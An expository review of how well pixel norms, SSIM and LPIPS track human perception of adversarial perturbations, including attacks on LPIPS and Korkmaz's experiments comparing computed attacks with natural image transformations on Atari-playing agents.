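In the first row, the 96 scattered pixels have 288 colour values, and the typical participant noticed the change when each value had moved by 31 steps, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 288 × 31 = 8,928. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every value in the picture, and people noticed it at about four steps per value. Although the two changes were equally visible, the second is 120 times larger by the ℓ1 norm and about eight times smaller by the ℓ∞ norm.

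Norms between these extremes do better. When s values each change by a steps, the ℓp norm is a · s^(1/p). With p = 3, the norm is about 205 for the scattered pixels and about 257 for the gradient change, if that change is even across the picture. The 3-norm fit best of all the measures that Sen and colleagues tried.

No pixel norm can correctly measure how visible a change is, because norms don't account for where people look. In the cat picture, one perturbation changed 288 red values scattered over the image, and another changed 288 around the eyes. At the same step size, the two have the same norm for any p. But people noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37.

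The distance also doesn't account for edges. In the panda picture, participants noticed a change to a large square when each value in it shifted by six steps. They noticed a change to the whole picture only at 9.5 steps, even though that change altered more values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

SSIM also failed the test. On the panda, the whole-picture change and the gradient change had clearly different SSIM values when people first noticed them. The earth mover's distance, which measures how far one picture's brightness values would have to shift to match the other's, failed too. It ignores where those values are in the picture, so a faint change to the whole picture produces a far larger distance than a strong change to a small box.

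An earlier experiment had already suggested this. According to Sen and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed people perturbed thumbnails at the same ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original, and found that people could put them in different categories. Perturbations with equal norms can therefore affect people differently. But the experiment measured what people thought the picture showed, and people usually notice a change at much smaller perturbations than it takes to make them mistake a cat for a dog.

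### How far the two experiments conflict

The two experiments gave consistent results for the older measures. Sen and colleagues found that pixel norms and SSIM do not match human thresholds, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that both correlated with perceptibility less well than LPIPS did. The results appear to conflict on distances taken from neural networks, but the two groups tested different things there.

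For the network distance that failed, Sen and colleagues used the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, rather than LPIPS. This layer reduces the picture to 2,048 numbers just before the network outputs a label, and training tends to remove information that does not affect the label. A few hundred coloured dots on a macaw hardly change which bird the picture shows, so it is unsurprising that they changed these numbers so little. LPIPS also compares the early layers, which preserve small details and their positions.

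Inception V3 was also the network that the PGD perturbation was computed to attack. The attack searches for changes that alter the network's output, which depends directly on the last hidden layer, so a large distance in that layer was almost guaranteed. The value of 13.6 shows that a network can react strongly to a change that people barely notice, which was the original discovery about adversarial perturbations. This value is weak evidence against a distance computed with a different network.

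The experiments also set different standards. For a correlation of 0.94, attacks with larger average distances need only be more visible on the whole. To pass the test by Sen and colleagues, a measure must have the same threshold for every kind of change to a picture. LPIPS might well meet the first standard and fail the second, given that PPGD and LPA differed so much in visibility at the same budget.

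Neither group measured LPIPS on pictures that were all just noticeable. Sen and colleagues published their participants' answers and their code, so someone could rebuild those pictures and calculate the LPIPS of each. In these experiments, LPIPS seems to order attacks by visibility better than the alternatives, but its visibility threshold for a single picture will remain unknown until someone does this.

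### Raising the distance with changes people miss

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can target it like any other network. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on the image patches used to develop LPIPS, for which people had judged which of two altered versions was closer to an original. They kept the 12,227 sets on which everyone had agreed, then perturbed the closer version until the measure ranked it as the farther one. Counting reversed rankings let them compare measures that use different scales.

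In the main test, PGD could change each value by just under 4/255. A second attack could change only one pixel, but by any amount. The last two columns of the table count only the sets where the measure agreed with people's ranking before the attack.

| Measure | Agreed with people at first | PGD reversed the ranking | One pixel reversed the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
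| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS agreed with people most often on ordinary alterations but was among the easiest to mislead. Accuracy and resistance to attack do not have to trade off, however. DISTS was nearly as accurate as LPIPS and withstood PGD better than the ℓ2 norm did, although a single pixel was enough to reverse two-thirds of its rankings. Where LPIPS with AlexNet had agreed with people, the two versions were on average 0.17 apart, so the rankings were not all close.

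The argument depends on the changes being invisible, and Ghildyal and Liu's evidence for this was small pixel errors and their own inspection of the pictures. A small pixel error is poor evidence by itself, as the experiment with the panda, macaw and cat showed. But the results of Laidlaw and colleagues make the claim plausible. At 4/255, their participants answered "different" for 11% of pairs, compared with 4.1% for identical pairs. Those participants saw whole photographs, though, while Ghildyal and Liu used patches of 64 × 64 pixels, in which one strongly altered pixel might be easier to spot.

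An attacker can mislead a measure without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 patches that they had warped to mislead LPIPS with AlexNet, added 20 steps of PGD, and scored the results with other measures. This reversed 43% of the previously correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% of those by DISTS and 26% of those by SSIM. A second measure is therefore only a partial check on the first.

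All these attacks push a distance up, which shows that a high LPIPS does not prove that people would see the change. This matters when researchers compare computed attacks with natural transformations. A perturbation computed against one image network may also disturb the network inside LPIPS, and so receive a larger distance than its visibility warrants. A plain blur or brightness shift does not tend to do this. Part of the difference between their distances could then come from the network's sensitivity rather than from what people see.

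In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make the LPIPS distance as large as possible by searching for the change that moves AlexNet's activations furthest while altering no pixel value by more than 0.05. Nearly every picture in their test set ended up with an LPIPS above 0.5, which they take as the point beyond which people can see a difference. They conclude that LPIPS failed on pictures that looked almost the same.

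Both figures in that comparison are doubtful. The 0.5 comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who used it as a budget at which people noticed 9% of the changes from one attack and 27% of those from the other. They computed LPIPS without the square or the learned weights, whereas *R-LPIPS* uses both, so 0.5 does not mean the same thing in the two papers. If brightness was measured from 0 to 1, the change of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, and some of the pictures on which LPIPS was supposedly wrong may have looked different to people. Participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed changes of only 8/255 in 39% of pairs. Ghazanfari and colleagues report no test with viewers that could settle this.

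### Keeping the distance low while the change stays visible

An attack can also err the other way, and find a change that people see but LPIPS hardly registers. The formula behind LPA shows why a limit on LPIPS invites this. LPA looks for the picture x̃ that maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

Here L measures how wrong the classifier f is about the correct label y, d is the LPIPS distance from the original x, and ε is the budget. While d is within the budget, the second term is zero, so only L counts. Once d exceeds the budget, the second term grows in proportion to the excess. If the search ends outside the budget, the program multiplies λ by ten and tries again.

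The search selects the most damaging picture within the budget, and this formula includes no reward for making a change hard to see. Larger changes generally do more damage, so the search will favour pictures for which LPIPS understates the size of the change.

The measure leaves some openings for this. In LPIPS with AlexNet, about half of the learned weights are zero, so a change that affected only those channels would add nothing to the distance. It is less clear how much an attacker can gain in practice. At a distance limit of 0.5, LPA misled a classifier trained to resist it 98.4% of the time, and people noticed the change in 27% of pairs. PPGD succeeded 68.6% of the time, and people noticed the change in 9% of pairs. The more effective search thus produced more visible changes under the same limit, as the argument predicts. Yet most pairs still passed as identical, so the limit had some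 effect on visibility.

That experiment used the version of LPIPS without learned weights, and the attackers were not looking for visible changes. It therefore does not establish how visible a low-distance change could be if someone deliberately searched for the most visible one. Measuring the visibility of what such a search finds would require a test with viewers.

### What hardened measures achieve

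Ghazanfari and colleagues try to repair the measure with R-LPIPS. They keep AlexNet unchanged and refit the channel weights to human choices. But at every training step, they first perturb one of the altered patches to make the predicted choice as wrong as possible, then adjust the weights to reduce the error. The resulting weights should depend less on channels that a small perturbation can easily disturb.

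The gain is modest. The score on the following tests measures agreement with human choices, and guessing would give about 50. The attack perturbs one of the two altered patches by up to 8/255.

| Kind of alteration | LPIPS, no attack | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS, no attack | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, such as blur and noise | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Made by neural networks | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
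| Enlarged pictures | 71.4 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 63.3 |
| Recoloured pictures | 65.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

R-LPIPS loses between two and five fewer points than LPIPS on the first three kinds, but it does slightly worse on recoloured pictures. Without an attack, it also scores almost four points lower than LPIPS on familiar alterations.

Ghazanfari and colleagues put more emphasis on their finding that R-LPIPS stayed very low under perturbations that drove LPIPS above 0.5. Even an attack aimed at R-LPIPS did not bring it near 0.5. This result is harder to interpret because human choices fix only the order of distances. The new weights may be smaller overall, which would lower R-LPIPS for visible and invisible changes alike.

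The same doubt affects their attacks on classifiers. When the attacks had to stay within 0.5 on R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, the accuracy of a classifier trained against such attacks fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the new attacks as stronger, and judge from sample pictures that the changes are invisible. But accuracy may have fallen because 0.5 on R-LPIPS permits larger changes. To find out, someone would have to show both sets of pictures to viewers and compare the attacks when their changes are equally visible.

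E-LPIPS reduces the problem in another way, by averaging the distance over many randomly transformed copies of the pictures. ST-LPIPS, designed by Ghildyal and Liu, changes parts of the network so that tiny shifts matter less. In their later test with warped patches and 20 steps of PGD, the attack reversed 33% of the rankings by E-LPIPS but only 13% of those by ST-LPIPS with AlexNet. However, those patches were computed to mislead ordinary LPIPS, so an attack aimed directly at ST-LPIPS would be a harder test. None of the hardened measures here has a mathematical guarantee, as Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge for their own.

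### When measures disagree

Recent papers often report several measures, and the results can conflict. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes attacks on programs that detect AI-generated pictures. These detectors compress a picture with part of an image generator, rebuild it, and compare the two versions. If they are very close, the generator probably made the original. The attacks perturb a generated picture so that the rebuilt version matches it less closely and the detector classifies it as real.

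One attack changes the compressed form of the picture as much as possible. The other directly increases the LPIPS distance between the picture and its rebuilt version. With a budget of 3/255, the detector did no better than guessing against either attack. Between the original and perturbed pictures, the SSIM was about 0.96 for both attacks, but the LPIPS distance was about 0.24 for the first and 0.38 for the second, which is over 50% higher.

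Demchenko and colleagues conclude that the first attack remains reasonably imperceptible and that the second is more apparent, but they did not test this on viewers. The second attack uses LPIPS in its search, so it may disturb the activations that LPIPS compares without being any easier to see. The budget of 3/255 lies between two that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, at which people judged 7% and 11% of pairs to be different. If those figures carry over, few people would notice either attack. LPIPS can also understate a visible change. Demchenko and colleagues found that JPEG compression received lower LPIPS values than the attacks even though it left significant artefacts.

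The conflict can change which method looks best. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs of people so that video generators cannot turn them into convincing fake videos. The paper compares this method with five others, all with a budget of 16/255.

| Method | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | PSNR in dB (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS (−) | 0.86 | 0.192 | 33.7 |
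| VGMShield | 0.84 | 0.191 | 33.2 |
| AdvDM | 0.84 | 0.205 | 32.6 |
| SDS (+) | 0.84 | 0.206 | 32.5 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.80 | 0.200 | 32.2 |
| MIST | 0.82 | 0.271 | 31.4 |

Anti-I2V comes last on SSIM, third on LPIPS and fifth on PSNR. Vu and colleagues explain that their method changes colour more than brightness, that people notice colour changes less, and that SSIM and PSNR penalise them too heavily. That may be true, but they have an interest in defending their own method, and only a test with viewers could confirm it. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the recolouring attack was the most visible of the seven attacks at the medium and strong settings, so colour changes do not always go unnoticed.

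Some disagreements between measures come from the way papers report the numbers. Dai and colleagues added a step that makes a standard attack less likely to push pixels to the limit of the budget, where they cause visible speckles. LPIPS fell by 31%, while MS-SSIM rose by only 3%. The two measures could still agree closely, because MS-SSIM cannot exceed 1. If it had been 0.90, a 3% rise would bring it to 0.927 and shrink the gap to 1 from 0.100 to 0.073, or by 27%. Percentage changes in different measures are comparable only if the measures have the same zero point, and even then equal percentages may not mean equal changes in visibility.

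### What a low value supports

Agreement between several measures is reassuring, but it does not replace a test with people, because a visible perturbation can score low on several measures at once. Without such a test, how the attack was computed matters most. A low average LPIPS distance is fair evidence that people comparing the pictures would seldom notice the changes if the search did not use LPIPS, but weaker evidence if the search used LPIPS as its limit. In both cases, the changes may still be visible in some of the pictures.

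Calling a distance low also requires a reference point. Laidlaw and colleagues provided one for a single version of LPIPS, using photographs of everyday things that people viewed for a second each. The experiments by Sen and colleagues and by Ghildyal and Liu also used photographs or patches of them. Game frames have flat backgrounds, hard edges and small moving objects, so a distance that corresponds to an invisible change in a photograph may correspond to an obvious change in a game frame.

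## What did distance measurements on game-playing agents find?

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz compared a computed attack on Atari-playing agents with six natural transformations. Most of the transformations had a lower LPIPS distance from the original frames than the attack did, and lowered the score by at least as much. Each agent used a network trained on a single game, as was typical of research at the time, so the results may not carry over to later systems.

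### High-sensitivity directions

Korkmaz defines formally what it means for a small change to do great damage. Let ξ be a rule that takes a frame s and a policy π and produces a perturbation. The rule is an (ε, δ)-high-sensitivity direction function if it meets two conditions:

d(s, s + ξ(s, π)) ≤ ε for every frame s

E[R with the perturbation] < δ · E[R without it]

Here d is the LPIPS distance, E is the average over many episodes, and R is the return, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. For example, if ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.5, each perturbed frame must be within 0.05 of its original, and the agent must lose more than half of its expected return.

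Because ξ can depend on π, this definition covers attacks computed from the agent's own network. Natural transformations have to meet the stricter definition of a fixed high-sensitivity direction, which depends only on the frame and must satisfy both conditions for every policy in a given set. For example, tilting every frame by one degree would qualify if the change stayed within ε and greatly reduced the return of all those policies.

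The experiments do not strictly test either definition. Korkmaz sets no values for ε and δ and reports the mean distance over an episode, whereas the definition limits the distance of each frame.

### The agents, the attack and the six transformations

The agents were double deep Q-networks. Each network estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

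The computed attack was the one by Carlini and Wagner. For each frame, it looks for the smallest perturbation that makes a different action come out on top:

minimise ‖ŝ − s‖ₚ subject to argmaxₐ Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmaxₐ Q(s, a)

Here ŝ is the perturbed frame, and argmaxₐ means the action with the highest value. The attacker needs the agent's network and must be able to alter frames while the game is running. The natural transformations work as follows:

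- **Brightness and contrast:** multiply every pixel value by α and add β.
- **Median blur:** replace each pixel with the median of the block of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels around it.
- **Rotation:** turn the frame by between 1.4 and 5 degrees.
- **Shift:** move the frame by one or two pixels in one or both directions.
- **Perspective change:** move the corners of the frame by at most one to three pixels, and stretch the rest to fit.
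- **Compression:** discard fine detail, as a JPEG file does.

Korkmaz measures the damage by its impact:

I = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

The clean score is the agent's score without a perturbation, and the minimum is a fixed lowest score for the game. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the agent's score to −20.8, so its impact was (21 + 20.8) / 42 = 0.995.

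### The distances and the damage

The first number in each cell is the mean LPIPS distance, and the second is the impact. Both are averages over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.066; 0.982 | 0.262; 0.451 | 0.613; 0.995 | 0.271; 0.928 | 0.134; 0.567 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.031; 0.966 | 0.011; 0.913 | 0.219; 1.000 | 0.215; 0.951 | 0.105; 0.663 |
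| Blur | 0.167; 0.979 | 0.071; 0.635 | 0.035; 1.000 | 0.144; 0.946 | 0.201; 0.589 |
| Rotation | 0.052; 0.997 | 0.028; 0.635 | 0.102; 0.990 | 0.042; 0.942 | 0.102; 0.581 |
| Shift | 0.049; 0.985 | 0.065; 0.865 | 0.246; 1.000 | 0.095; 0.935 | 0.117; 0.623 |
| Compression | 0.024; 0.980 | 0.133; 0.884 | 0.251; 0.962 | 0.225; 0.803 | 0.159; 0.578 |
| Perspective | 0.040; 0.998 | 0.012; 0.865 | 0.014; 0.996 | 0.042; 0.968 | 0.044; 0.624 |

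The gap in distance is largest in Pong, where the Carlini-Wagner attack has a distance of 0.6134 and an impact of 0.995, while the perspective change has a distance of 0.0140 and an impact of 0.996. In JamesBond, the brightness change has a smaller distance than the attack (0.011 against 0.2622) and a larger impact (0.913 against 0.451).

The table has 30 pairings of a natural transformation with a game. In 27 of them, the transformation is closer to the original than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and in 22 of those 27 it is also more damaging. Korkmaz selected the transformation settings for each game, but blur in BankHeist (0.1672 against 0.0657) and both blur and compression in TimePilot (0.2014 and 0.1592 against 0.1336) are still farther from the original than the attack.

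The evidence on damage is weaker than the count of 22 makes it appear. In BankHeist, Pong and Riverraid, nearly every change reduced the agent's score to near the minimum, so the impact cannot show which attacks are stronger. In TimePilot, the impacts range only from 0.567 to 0.663, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.27, so the differences could easily be chance. The clearest difference is in JamesBond, where the agent scored 285 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 45 under the brightness change, with standard errors of about 25 and 7.

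At least one cell looks like a mistake. The distance for rotation in TimePilot is identical to the one in Pong, including the standard error (0.1020 ± 0.0115), although the rotation was 5 degrees in one game and 3 in the other. The impact in the same cell is also inconsistent with the agent's scores. Rotation left the TimePilot agent with 3,150 points and the brightness change left it with 3,180, so rotation should have a slightly higher impact, but the reported impacts are 0.581 for rotation and 0.663 for brightness. The preprint and the published version contain the same figures. The main comparison does not depend on this cell.

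### Agents trained to resist attacks

Korkmaz also tested agents that had been through adversarial training, which prepares a network for perturbed inputs. The first method, SA-DDQN (state-adversarial double deep Q-network), adds a penalty during training:

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the agent's preferred action in the true frame s, and B(s) contains all frames within a set ℓp distance of s. The inner part finds the frame in B(s) where some other action scores highest relative to a*. Training lowers that action's score minus the score of a* until a* leads by at least c everywhere in B(s), after which the penalty stops falling.

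The second method, RADIAL, calculates the highest and lowest value each action could have under any perturbation within the budget. It penalises overlap between the ranges of two actions, and the penalty is larger when the actions' values on the true frame are further apart. Both methods define a small perturbation by its ℓp norm.

The next table gives the impacts for all three kinds of agent at the same settings as before. The values for the ordinary agent in BankHeist differ slightly from those in the first table because they also differ in the paper.

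| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
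| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training gave little protection here. The one exception was the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist, which blur hardly affected (0.003). In the same game, blur ruined the performance of the ordinary agent (0.983) and the RADIAL agent (0.985).

Korkmaz also makes the stronger claim that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. This table cannot support that claim, because almost all the agents collapsed. Korkmaz's evidence comes from a further experiment that varied the strength of changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. When the brightness shift β was between 3.1 and 20, the impact on the adversarially trained agent was close to 1, while the ordinary agent lost almost nothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a shift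 of 3.1 changes brightness by little more than 1%.

Adversarial training helps against the perturbations it is designed for. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that SA-DQN, a close relative of SA-DDQN, kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong under two computed attacks. In BankHeist, one version of SA-DQN fell from 1,249 to 966 under PGD, while another fell only from 1,236 to 1,232. RADIAL stayed at 1,342.

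Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, notes that SA-DDQN is certified, meaning it has a mathematical guarantee, for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Yet the Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller perturbations that changed the agent's preferred action. A changed action does not necessarily lower the score, so this finding is compatible with the agent's high scores under attack.

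The 2021 paper also suggests why brightness is a weak point. Perturbations computed against SA-DDQN agents had more broad, gradual changes across the frame and less fine patterning than those computed against ordinary agents. Korkmaz infers that adversarial training may make an agent more sensitive to broad changes, of which brightness is the simplest.

Blur removes fine detail, so this explanation also fits the SA-DDQN agent's resistance to blur in BankHeist. It does not explain why blur ruined the RADIAL agent's performance in the same game, or why compression, which also removes fine detail, had an impact of 0.960 on the SA-DDQN agent.

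### The argument against ℓp norms

Korkmaz concludes from these experiments that ℓp bounds are a poor standard of imperceptibility, because small rotations and shifts have large norms but are closer to the original by LPIPS than a norm-based attack, and do as much damage. Training an agent only against perturbations with a small norm therefore leaves out other changes people would not see. Korkmaz adds that the usual attacks assume an attacker who knows the agent's network and can alter its observations in real time, whereas a natural transformation needs no such knowledge.

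The example of a line moved by one pixel showed that the objection to ℓp norms is sound, and the objection doesn't depend on LPIPS. The brightness experiment supports it less well than the rotations and shifts do, because adding 3.1 to every pixel is a small change by the ℓ∞ norm too. That change exceeds the 1/255 for which SA-DDQN is certified but is well within the 8/255 that is conventional for small colour pictures. The failure at that strength shows that the agent's ℓ∞ training budget was too small to include the change.

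The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a pixel norm and does not constrain the LPIPS distance. The distance of 0.6134 in Pong therefore shows that the two measures give different results for this perturbation, but not which is closer to what a person would see. LPIPS may also overstate the visibility of a computed perturbation, as the attacks on LPIPS showed.

The settings make the comparison harder to interpret. Korkmaz used different values in each game, such as a rotation of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot. Korkmaz does not explain how these values were chosen and lists none for compression or the Carlini-Wagner attack. If someone increased each transformation until the agent failed, the high impacts partly result from that search. The search would also have used information about the agent, its score, though it would not have needed access to the network.

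A fairer test would run every change at many strengths and compare the impacts at equal distances. Korkmaz compares each transformation at one strength with the attack at one strength, and other strengths could have given different results. A weaker version of the attack might have done the same damage at a much lower distance, particularly in Pong, where the attack brought the agent's score close to the minimum.

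### Were the changes imperceptible?

Korkmaz describes the natural transformations as visually imperceptible, based on sample frames and LPIPS distances, but reports no test with human viewers. The paper also doesn't name the network used to compute LPIPS, so its values can't be compared with those from the studies of human perception. Those studies also used photographs rather than game frames.

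The brightness settings allow a rough check. Pixel values must run from 0 to 255, because adding 40 on a scale from 0 to 1 would turn the whole screen white. The table is based on the assumption that results below 0 become 0 and results above 255 become 255.

| Game | α and β | Black (0) | Dark grey (100) | Mid-grey (128) | Light grey (200) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamesBond | 0.9, +20 | 20 | 110 | 135 | 200 | 0.011 |
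| BankHeist | 1.2, +40 | 40 | 160 | 194 | 255 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 1.7, +40 | 40 | 210 | 255 | 255 | 0.219 |
| TimePilot | 2.4, −260 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 220 | 0.105 |
| Riverraid | 2.4, −275 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 205 | 0.215 |

Only the JamesBond setting is mild, though it still makes black areas 20 steps brighter. In BankHeist, a dark grey of 100 rises by 60 steps, more than seven times the conventional budget of eight. In Riverraid, a mid-grey of 128 drops to about 32, and everything below 115 turns black. Anyone comparing the original and altered frames would see the difference if the game contains such greys, and even someone who had never seen the original might find the picture oddly dark.

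The LPIPS distance for BankHeist is still only 0.031. This is poor evidence that the change is invisible, because LPIPS can respond very little to changes in brightness and contrast.

The geometric changes also vary in how visible they are. The one-pixel shift in JamesBond is hard to see. A 3-degree rotation, as in Pong, tilts a horizontal line across an 84-pixel frame so that one end is 4.4 pixels higher than the other, and the 5-degree rotation in TimePilot makes the difference over 7 pixels. The tilt would probably be obvious next to the original frame, though a person who saw only the tilted game might think it was normal.

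Some settings may also remove information that any player needs. A 3 × 3 median filter erases a bright object on a dark background if the object never covers more than four pixels in any 3 × 3 block. The Pong ball is tiny, so blur could erase it while hardly changing the rest of the frame, which would be consistent with a distance of 0.0351 and an impact of 1. A person couldn't hit an invisible ball either, so the agent's failure would not then show a weakness specific to the agent. Whether this happened depends on the size of the frame when it was blurred, which the paper does not state.

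### Follow-ups and an independent test

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) applies the same kinds of transformation as Korkmaz's earlier work, except the shift. It again calls them imperceptible by the LPIPS formula, but lists no distances and adds no evidence from viewers.

The 2024 paper is mainly about which pixels the agent's decisions are sensitive to. For every frame in a set of episodes, Korkmaz computes the change that would most quickly move the policy away from its preferred action, then finds the single direction that best summarises all these changes. Korkmaz uses a score to compare the direction from transformed episodes with the one from normal episodes. The score is 1 if the new direction captures the agent's original sensitivities as well as the old one did, and 0 if it captures none of them.

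In Pong, two sets of normal episodes scored 0.49 against each other because episodes differ. Compression scored 0.49, perspective change 0.43, brightness 0.17, rotation 0.14 and blur 0.08. So changes that Korkmaz groups together as imperceptible affect the agent in quite different ways. The Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.04.

The same paper reports the Carlini-Wagner attack settings that lowered the return most. If the 2023 experiments used similar settings, the attack was tuned to lower the return rather than to keep the distance small, which would help explain the distance of 0.6134 in Pong.

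A workshop paper from the same year, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, restates the 2023 results and reuses the figure on varying strengths, so it is not a new test. On a web page about *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz lists as a highlight that standard reinforcement learning "is robust to imperceptible natural perturbations". That is true of the weak brightness changes. But the paper also calls the changes in its main table imperceptible, and the ordinary agents collapsed under most of them, so both statements can be true only if "imperceptible" means something different in each.

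Sun and colleagues independently tested four of the transformations in Pong and in Freeway, where the agent must cross a busy road. Without perturbation, the ordinary agent scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway. The table gives the scores under each transformation.

| Change | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, ordinary | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
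| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

Ordinary agents still collapsed in Pong, even with a rotation of 1 degree instead of 3. In Freeway, the same changes lowered the ordinary agent's score by between a fifth and a half, so the damage depends heavily on the game. The results do not support the general claim that adversarial training makes agents more fragile. SA-DQN did better than the ordinary agent in five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and equally badly in one. But Sun and colleagues did not test the weak brightness changes that the claim is mainly based on.

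They also tried a defence called DMBP, which uses recent frames and an image generator to reconstruct the true frame before the agent sees it. In Pong, it brought the score back to 20 under brightness changes and blur, 14.6 under rotation and 17.8 under the shift. The blur in this test therefore probably left some trace of the ball. After further training on rotated or shifted frames, the defence also worked on Korkmaz's larger Pong settings, where the agent scored 20 under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels in one direction and one in the other.

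Sun and colleagues object that Korkmaz's claim about visibility "only holds for small perturbations", and that people can easily detect the larger rotation and shift in Pong. They support this with sample pictures rather than a test on viewers, and they were presenting a rival attack as stealthier. Still, the 4.4-pixel tilt makes their objection plausible.

Their distance measurements in Freeway also show how much the comparison depends on the strength of the attack. A rotation of 1 degree had an LPIPS distance of 0.0351, compared with 0.0018 for PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 0.1669 for PGD with a budget of 15/255. Against an agent defended by a different image generator, rotation did slightly more damage than PGD at either budget, with scores of 27.2 under rotation, 30.0 under the weaker attack and 29.0 under the stronger one. A researcher who ran only the stronger attack would find rotation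 both closer to the original image and more damaging, as Korkmaz usually did, even though rotation was about twenty times further away than the weaker attack.

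## What does a tenfold or hundredfold gap in distance tell us?

A tenfold or hundredfold gap in distance usually shows that two perturbations differ in whatever the distance measures, but it does not show that one is ten or a hundred times harder to see. In some cases a viewer would notice no difference between them.

### Why researchers cite large gaps

Chance rarely produces a tenfold or hundredfold gap. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, the mean LPIPS distance in Pong is 0.6134 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.0140 for the perspective change, a ratio of about 44. The standard errors over ten runs are 0.0271 and 0.0018. Even if each mean were off by two standard errors in the direction that narrows the gap, the ratio would be about 32 (0.5592 / 0.0176). But standard errors measure only the variation between runs, so they would not reveal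 a mistake that affected every run alike, such as giving the frames to the network on the wrong brightness scale.

A large gap can also reverse the ranking of attacks by stealth. A computed attack with a smaller pixel norm than a change to the whole picture can have a much larger LPIPS distance. If the two LPIPS values were 10% apart, a different backbone might restore the pixel-norm ranking, but a 44-fold gap would probably remain. If researchers call both changes imperceptible, a gap that large is a reason to doubt that the two are alike and to check whether each is imperceptible.

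Even in Korkmaz's results, the attack is at least ten times as far from the original as the natural transformation in only four of the 30 combinations of transformation and game. For the perspective change, the ratio of the two distances ranges from 1.7 in BankHeist to 44 in Pong.

### Ratios and rankings

Whether a ratio means anything depends on the scale. A table twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet, so length is a ratio scale. Temperature in degrees Celsius is not, because 20 °C and 10 °C convert to 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is not twice 50. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the time between them.

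LPIPS is a ratio scale for differences in network activity, so a distance of 0.6 is twice as large a difference as 0.3. As a scale of visibility, it may be only ordinal. Taking the square root of every distance keeps the frames in the same order but reduces the Pong ratio from 44 to about 6.6. (This figure is exact only if all the frames in an episode have the same distance, because the root of an average is not the average of the roots.) Korkmaz used the squared formula, but other researchers take the root, so the same experiment could have produced either ratio. Squaring Korkmaz's distances again would raise the ratio to about 1,900.

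We cannot use the human judgements behind LPIPS to decide which of these versions is right, because people said only which of two pictures was closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues first tried a training rule that pushed the two distances apart by the same margin every time, but it worked less well than the small network they adopted, which sets no fixed margin. A given difference in LPIPS may therefore not always matter equally to people, though the experiment was only preliminary.

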